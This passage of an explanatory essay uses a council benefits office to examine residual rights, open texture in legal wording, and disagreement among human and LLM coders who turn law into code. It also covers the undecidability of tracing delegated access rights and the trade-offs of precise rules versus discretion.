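The two can bargain once the situation is clear, so in the model a worthwhile second run still happens. Ownership matters because it affects how they divide the gain, and therefore what each does beforehand. Suppose the run would earn the publisher £10,000 and cost the printer £4,000, leaving £6,000 to share. If the printer owns the press and they split the gain equally, the publisher gets £3,000. Suppose also that the extra demand exists only if she first spends £4,000 on advertising. The campaign would leave them £2,000 better off in total but the publisher £1,000 worse off, so she doesn't run it. If she owned the press, she could order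 the run, keep the £6,000 and afford the campaign. The printer would then have less reason to build up an efficient workshop, because the publisher could decide how to use it. Oliver Hart, in *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, later compared residual rights to any other good, in that it is sometimes best for one owner to hold them all and sometimes for several to split them.

The benefits office has a similar gap. Suppose that under version 7 of the model, experienced officers would agree with suspension for 70 of every 100 claims that score about 0.8. The supplier then changes how version 8 calculates scores, and the figure falls to 50. The threshold is the same, but a score of 0.8 now indicates a weaker case for suspension. The analytics unit has the right to set the threshold and the supplier is responsible for the model, but the council never gave anyone the right to decide how strong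 a case a given score should indicate.

If the contract does not give the council a say over updates, control over them depends on where the software runs. The supplier can release version 8 on its own servers and the council may find out afterwards, but software on the council's own computers does not change until the council installs the update. Ownership does not help settle disputes inside the council, such as one between the analytics unit and the head of benefits, because both work for the same owner.

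The council can't foresee every such case, but it can name someone to decide the cases it has missed. For example, it could write that the head of benefits decides any question about the scoring system that no other rule settles, and must report each such decision to the audit committee within a month. That sentence may be the most important in the document, particularly if the rest is short. Beanstalk's developers held a residual right, the power to pause their system, which mattered more than the vote.

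The sentence may lead the analysts to put less work into choosing a threshold if they expect the head of benefits to overrule them. Grossman and Hart point out that an owner cannot promise to intervene only when it would be useful, because residual powers are by definition those nobody can specify in advance.

### Words with unclear edges

The analytics unit might reply that nothing is missing from the scheme, because the right to set a threshold includes deciding what a score of 0.8 should mean. Somebody then has to decide whether the scheme omits the case, which depends on what "threshold" means.

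The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called this feature of rules *open texture*. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), he considered a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers an ordinary car, but may or may not cover an electric toy car. Hart argued that drafters cannot remove such doubts because they cannot foresee every combination of facts and have not settled what they would want in the cases they did not foresee. A council that banned vehicles to keep its park quiet may never have considered whether quiet matters more than getting an ambulance to an injured visitor.

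Suppose the benefits office has a policy that a person must make every "significant decision" about a claimant. The EU's data protection law uses similar wording, giving people rights over automated decisions that "significantly" affect them. Stopping £700 a month is significant, and correcting a misspelt name isn't. A payment that arrives three days late might be trivial for one claimant and cause another to miss her rent.

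The council could replace the word with a figure, such as £100 a month. A program could apply that rule, but it would treat a £90 suspension as insignificant even if the claimant had nothing else to live on. Adding "or the claimant's only income" would cover that case, but somebody would then have to decide whether a loan from the claimant's sister counts as income.

Most decisions are far from these edges, so open texture affects only a small share of cases, but those are the ones people are likely to dispute. A formal notation can't make the judgement in such cases, though it can record who is to make it. For example, the office's decision table could have a column headed "Significant?", which a named officer fills in and explains.

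If a language model filled in the column, the judgement would be easier to overlook, because a one-word answer looks like a fact about English when it may be a choice between two defensible readings. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) describes American judges who have consulted such models about contested words. Judge Kevin Newsom used ChatGPT to test the meaning of "landscaping" and "physically restrained". According to the paper, an interpretation should ideally come with a public justification that others can criticise, appeal against or distinguish in later cases.

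### Several coders, one text

Anyone who turns a rule into code has to make choices like these, often without noticing. In late 2020, an Australian research team tested how much these choices vary by having three legally trained research assistants independently code parts of the country's Copyright Act. They used Turnip, a computer language for expressing duties and permissions, in which a stronger rule can override a weaker one.

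In the first week, the coders worked alone on four exceptions to copyright, such as the one for research or study. In the second, they met for two hours to agree on a list of terms, then worked alone on three other sections. The researchers measured the similarity of two coders' work by dividing the number of items they shared by the average number each had written. If one coder wrote 40 terms, another wrote 60 and five terms appeared in both lists, the similarity would be 5/50 = 10%.

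| Average similarity | Week 1 | Week 2, after the meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Terms, as submitted | 4% | 58% |
| Terms, after the researchers standardised names and format | 40% | 85% |
| Rules, as submitted | 0% | 1% |
| Rules, after the researchers standardised names and format | 17% | 39% |

The zero overstates how much the coders disagreed, because Turnip lets one coder write "if A or B, then C" as a single rule and another write it as two, and the measure counts these as different although they have the same effect. The rise in shared terms is unsurprising, since the coders had just agreed on a list of them. With three participants and different sections each week, the percentages are weak evidence of how other coders would do.

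Some of the differences would matter in court, however. One coder treated "research or study" as a single condition while another separated the two, and an Australian court had considered them separately. The Act also lists matters to which a decision-maker "shall" have regard. One of the three coders recorded them as plain facts instead of obligations, so a program using that version would have no record that anyone had to consider them.

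#### From no tickets to hundreds

Programmers can implement even a numerical rule with very different results. Robohub reported from a conference on an experiment in which Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Greg Conti asked 52 programmers to automate the enforcement of speed limits. According to Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability*, a car's sensor recorded its speed over an hour-long commute, and each programmer wrote a program to issue mock tickets. The results ranged from no tickets to a ticket for every sensor reading above the limit.

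The programmers agreed on what the limit was but had to decide what counted as one offence. If a sensor takes a reading every second and a car is slightly too fast for 90 seconds, a program could issue 90 tickets, or one, or none if it allows a small margin. A police officer with a speed gun rarely faces this question because she takes so few readings. The car in the experiment also exceeded the limit on hills when the driver had set its cruise control exactly at the limit, which is a good reason to allow a margin. The programmers had no legal training, and lawyers might have agreed more closely, but the speed limit does not define what counts as one offence.

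#### When language models write the code

Researchers now use language models for this work, partly because doing it by hand is slow. *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs* (Horner, Mateis and colleagues, 2025) cites anecdotal reports that an experienced coder may code only four or five pages of regulation a day.

To see whether such models agree, a researcher needs to compare what their code decides and not just how it looks. Take this sentence from an imaginary staff manual: "A caseworker may suspend a payment if the claimant has not replied and the payment is under £500 or the manager agrees." Let *n* be true if the claimant has not replied, *u* if the payment is under £500 and *m* if the manager agrees. The sentence has two readings:

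- *n* ∧ (*u* ∨ *m*), so the claimant must have failed to reply in every case;
- (*n* ∧ *u*) ∨ *m*, so the manager's agreement is enough by itself.

The two formulas use the same three conditions and give the same result in six of the eight possible combinations. They differ only when the claimant has replied and the manager agrees to the suspension, whatever the amount.

Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, searched for disagreements of this kind automatically. They asked nine language models to turn ten provisions of EU law into formulas, which gave 360 pairs of versions of the same provision. A language model then matched the concepts across versions, and a solver found every combination of facts on which two versions disagreed. Of the 360 pairs, 304 had enough in common for a useful comparison, and about half of those disagreed on at least one case. Versions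 with more matching concepts were, if anything, slightly more likely to disagree. Vernie and Grabmair report that *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models* (2026), by David Graus, also found some models of the law that resembled a human-made version in structure but often gave different results.

One disagreement concerned the AI Act's ban on systems that infer a person's race from biometric data. The article has an exception that mentions law enforcement. Four models' versions prohibited an imaginary company from selling such a system to the police, and four allowed it. The four that allowed it treated law enforcement as an exception in its own right, while the others also required the data to have been acquired lawfully. Legal commentators disagree about the same clause, so the models' split reflected a real ambiguity in the text.

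Another disagreement came from one model's mistake. A consumer-protection rule treats a contract term as not individually negotiated if the supplier drafted it in advance, and puts the burden of proof on a supplier who claims otherwise. The model required both that the term was drafted in advance and that the supplier could not prove negotiation, while the other models correctly treated either condition as enough.

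"About half" may overstate the disagreement. A pair of versions counts as disagreeing even if they differ only in a case that would almost never occur. The models saw a single article without the definitions, guidance or court decisions that a lawyer would consult, and nobody independently checked the matching of concepts. The figure could also understate the problem, because the method cannot detect a mistake that every model makes.

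A single model can also produce different results from the same instructions, as Horner and colleagues found even after setting their models to vary their output as little as possible. One set of rules they examined listed when a telephone company may close a customer's complaint but left out the general duty to keep it open. Under a system that permits whatever it does not forbid, that omission would let the company close any complaint. Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* summarises a US project on food and health benefits in seven states. The project found that language models could help to write the code but needed outside knowledge and human oversight wherever the policy was complex.

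The council could make use of these disagreements by having two people, or a person and a model, code the staff manual separately and having a program list the cases on which their versions differ. Someone must then choose between the readings, and the council should assign and record the right to make that choice. The council can rewrite the disputed sentence in its own manual, but it has less freedom with a statute, because a court may later prefer the other reading. Australian courts cannot advise in advance which reading is correct, since they may rule only on an actual dispute.

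### Can a program trace every right?

Suppose the council has settled every word and all its coders agree. It may still want to know whether its rules on delegation could give somebody a right that nobody meant them to have. Here are two rules that each look harmless:

1. A team manager who goes on leave may pass her right to approve large suspensions to a caseworker.
2. A caseworker may pass any right she holds to her AI agent, so that it can prepare her cases.

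The manager would object to a rule that let software approve suspensions, and neither of these does so by itself. Together they do.

| | Manager | Caseworker | Caseworker's agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | May approve | – | – |
| After the manager arranges cover | May approve | May approve | – |
| After the caseworker sets up her agent | May approve | May approve | May approve |

The agent can now approve a £700 suspension that it drafted itself. The scheme of delegation tokens has a rule that would block the last step, because it lets a holder pass on a delegated right only with the original holder's permission.

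A reader can find this leak in a minute, but an organisation with hundreds of rules would want a program to look for such leaks. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) studied whether such a program could exist. It represented a computer system as a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each thing they might use, and rights in the cells. A command checks that certain rights are present, then changes the table by adding or removing rights, rows or columns. The *safety problem* is to determine whether any sequence of commands could give a particular user a particular right.

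They proved that no algorithm can solve this problem for every system of this kind. The proof shows that the commands can simulate any computer program. Rights in the cells represent the program's data, commands carry out its steps, and new rows add memory as needed. The commands can be arranged so that a certain right leaks only if the simulated program reaches its final step. An algorithm that always detected leaks could therefore determine whether any program will eventually stop, which Alan Turing had proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do.

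#### What a restricted language can promise

The result is about all possible systems, but the benefits office has only one. Suppose it has 12 people and agents and five rights they can hold. There are then 60 possible facts of the form "this person or agent holds this right". If the rules only ever add rights, a program can apply them repeatedly until nothing new appears, which takes at most 60 additions, and it would find the agent's approval right almost at once.

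Rules that remove rights make this harder, because the order of events then matters. The program can ignore the removals and work out the worst case. As long as no rule depends on somebody *lacking* a right, anything that cannot happen in the worst case also cannot happen in practice. This method does raise some false alarms. For example, the program would report the leak even if the manager's leave always ended before the caseworker could set up her agent.

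The calculation depends on a fixed list of 12. An AI agent that can create sub-agents and pass its rights to them removes that limit, and the ability to create new holders is one of the features that make the general problem unsolvable. An organisation can avoid this problem by restricting what its rules may do, but each restriction rules out something the organisation might want.

| Restriction | What a program can then do | What the organisation gives up |
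|---|---|---|
| Nobody can create new holders | Search a finite, though possibly huge, set of arrangements | Agents that create sub-agents |
| Each command makes only one change | Always reach an answer, though perhaps slowly | A single command that opens a case file and makes the caseworker its owner |
| Only a few fixed rules for taking and granting rights | Answer in time proportional to the size of the system | Rules of its own, such as the £500 limit |

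According to O'Reilly's *Foundational Results*, Jones, Lipton and Snyder published the system in the last row in the same year as the impossibility result. The claim in the middle row had a flawed proof for many years, until Tripunitara and Li found the error and gave a correct proof in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*.

This limit is therefore the easiest of the three for the council to accept. The council could cap the number of sub-agents, or forbid anyone to pass approval rights to an agent, and lose little. A company that runs thousands of agents, each able to create and instruct others, would lose more from such rules. Either organization could pass the check and still have a leak, because the table covers only what the rules permit. It would not show, for example, that a manager had written her password on a note.

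### The cost of precision

One response to all this is to write more rules and make them more exact. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott described how this can go wrong. He called a society *legible* when officials have simplified it so that they can count and manage it from the centre. German foresters, for example, replaced mixed woodland with rows of a single kind of tree, which made the timber easy to measure. The first trees grew well, but later ones did badly, partly because the foresters had removed the variety of plants that kept the soil healthy.

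Scott thought that formal rules likewise depend on practical knowledge that they leave out. He cited Paris taxi drivers who protested by obeying every traffic regulation, which brought the streets to a standstill. A caseworker could also cause harm by following a detailed checklist exactly. If no item covers hospital stays, she can complete the list correctly, suspend a hospital patient's payments and cite it if someone complains.

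Scott chose these illustrations to support his argument. *Code-ifying the Law* (Escher, Bilik and colleagues, 2024) tests more directly how precision affects discretion. Fifteen teams had up to five hours to turn part of the US Bankruptcy Code into a program that advises people on their debts. Nine teams consisted of one or two computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with a law student. Under the Bankruptcy Code, bankruptcy does not normally cancel a student loan, but it can if repayment would cause "undue hardship". The statute leaves judges to interpret that phrase. Most American courts require the borrower to prove three things, including that she cannot maintain a minimal standard of living while repaying. Others apply a more lenient test that considers all the circumstances.

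Most of the resulting programs gave incorrect legal advice and applied a standard that was too harsh, and none of the participants recognised the errors in their finished programs. Adding a law student didn't solve the problem, because the partners reasoned differently and struggled to communicate. The computer scientists thought the task was simple and spent a median of about seven minutes researching the law, compared with 31 for the law students. One computer scientist noticed that the team's interpretation would let fraudsters escape their debts by taking out a student loan, and said that this didn't seem right but was how the text appeared to read.

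The participants were students and recent graduates working for an afternoon, so an experienced company might do much better. The study also tested people who write rules, not officials who apply them, so it cannot show whether exact rules make caseworkers less thoughtful. It shows that when a law is translated into exact rules, a judge's discretion can disappear without anyone deciding to abolish it, and the resulting rules may be stricter than the law.

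There is also a good case for limiting discretion with written rules. In her early 1970s essay on the women's movement, *The Tyranny of Structurelessness*, Jo Freeman argued that a group without formal rules is still led by the people with the right friends. Other members cannot challenge or remove these leaders because nobody has written down what power they hold. Similarly, when a policy lets caseworkers suspend payments "where appropriate", a claimant who knows a councillor can argue about what is appropriate, but one without such a contact has no rule to cite. Discretion can also be unfair, as it was with the judges in Green's review who treated Black defendants more harshly.

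Scott's worry and Freeman's apply to different parts of a decision. Exact rules are most useful for setting who may decide and what they may never do, because a claimant can enforce such rules. In the benefits office, these would include the £500 limit and a ban on suspending payments to anyone in hospital. The reasons for sparing someone are harder to list in advance, so the council could let a caseworker reject any recommendation for a reason of her own, as long as she writes it down. She might still be more generous to claimants she finds sympathetic, but the audit committee could at least use her written reasons to compare the people she spared with those she did not.
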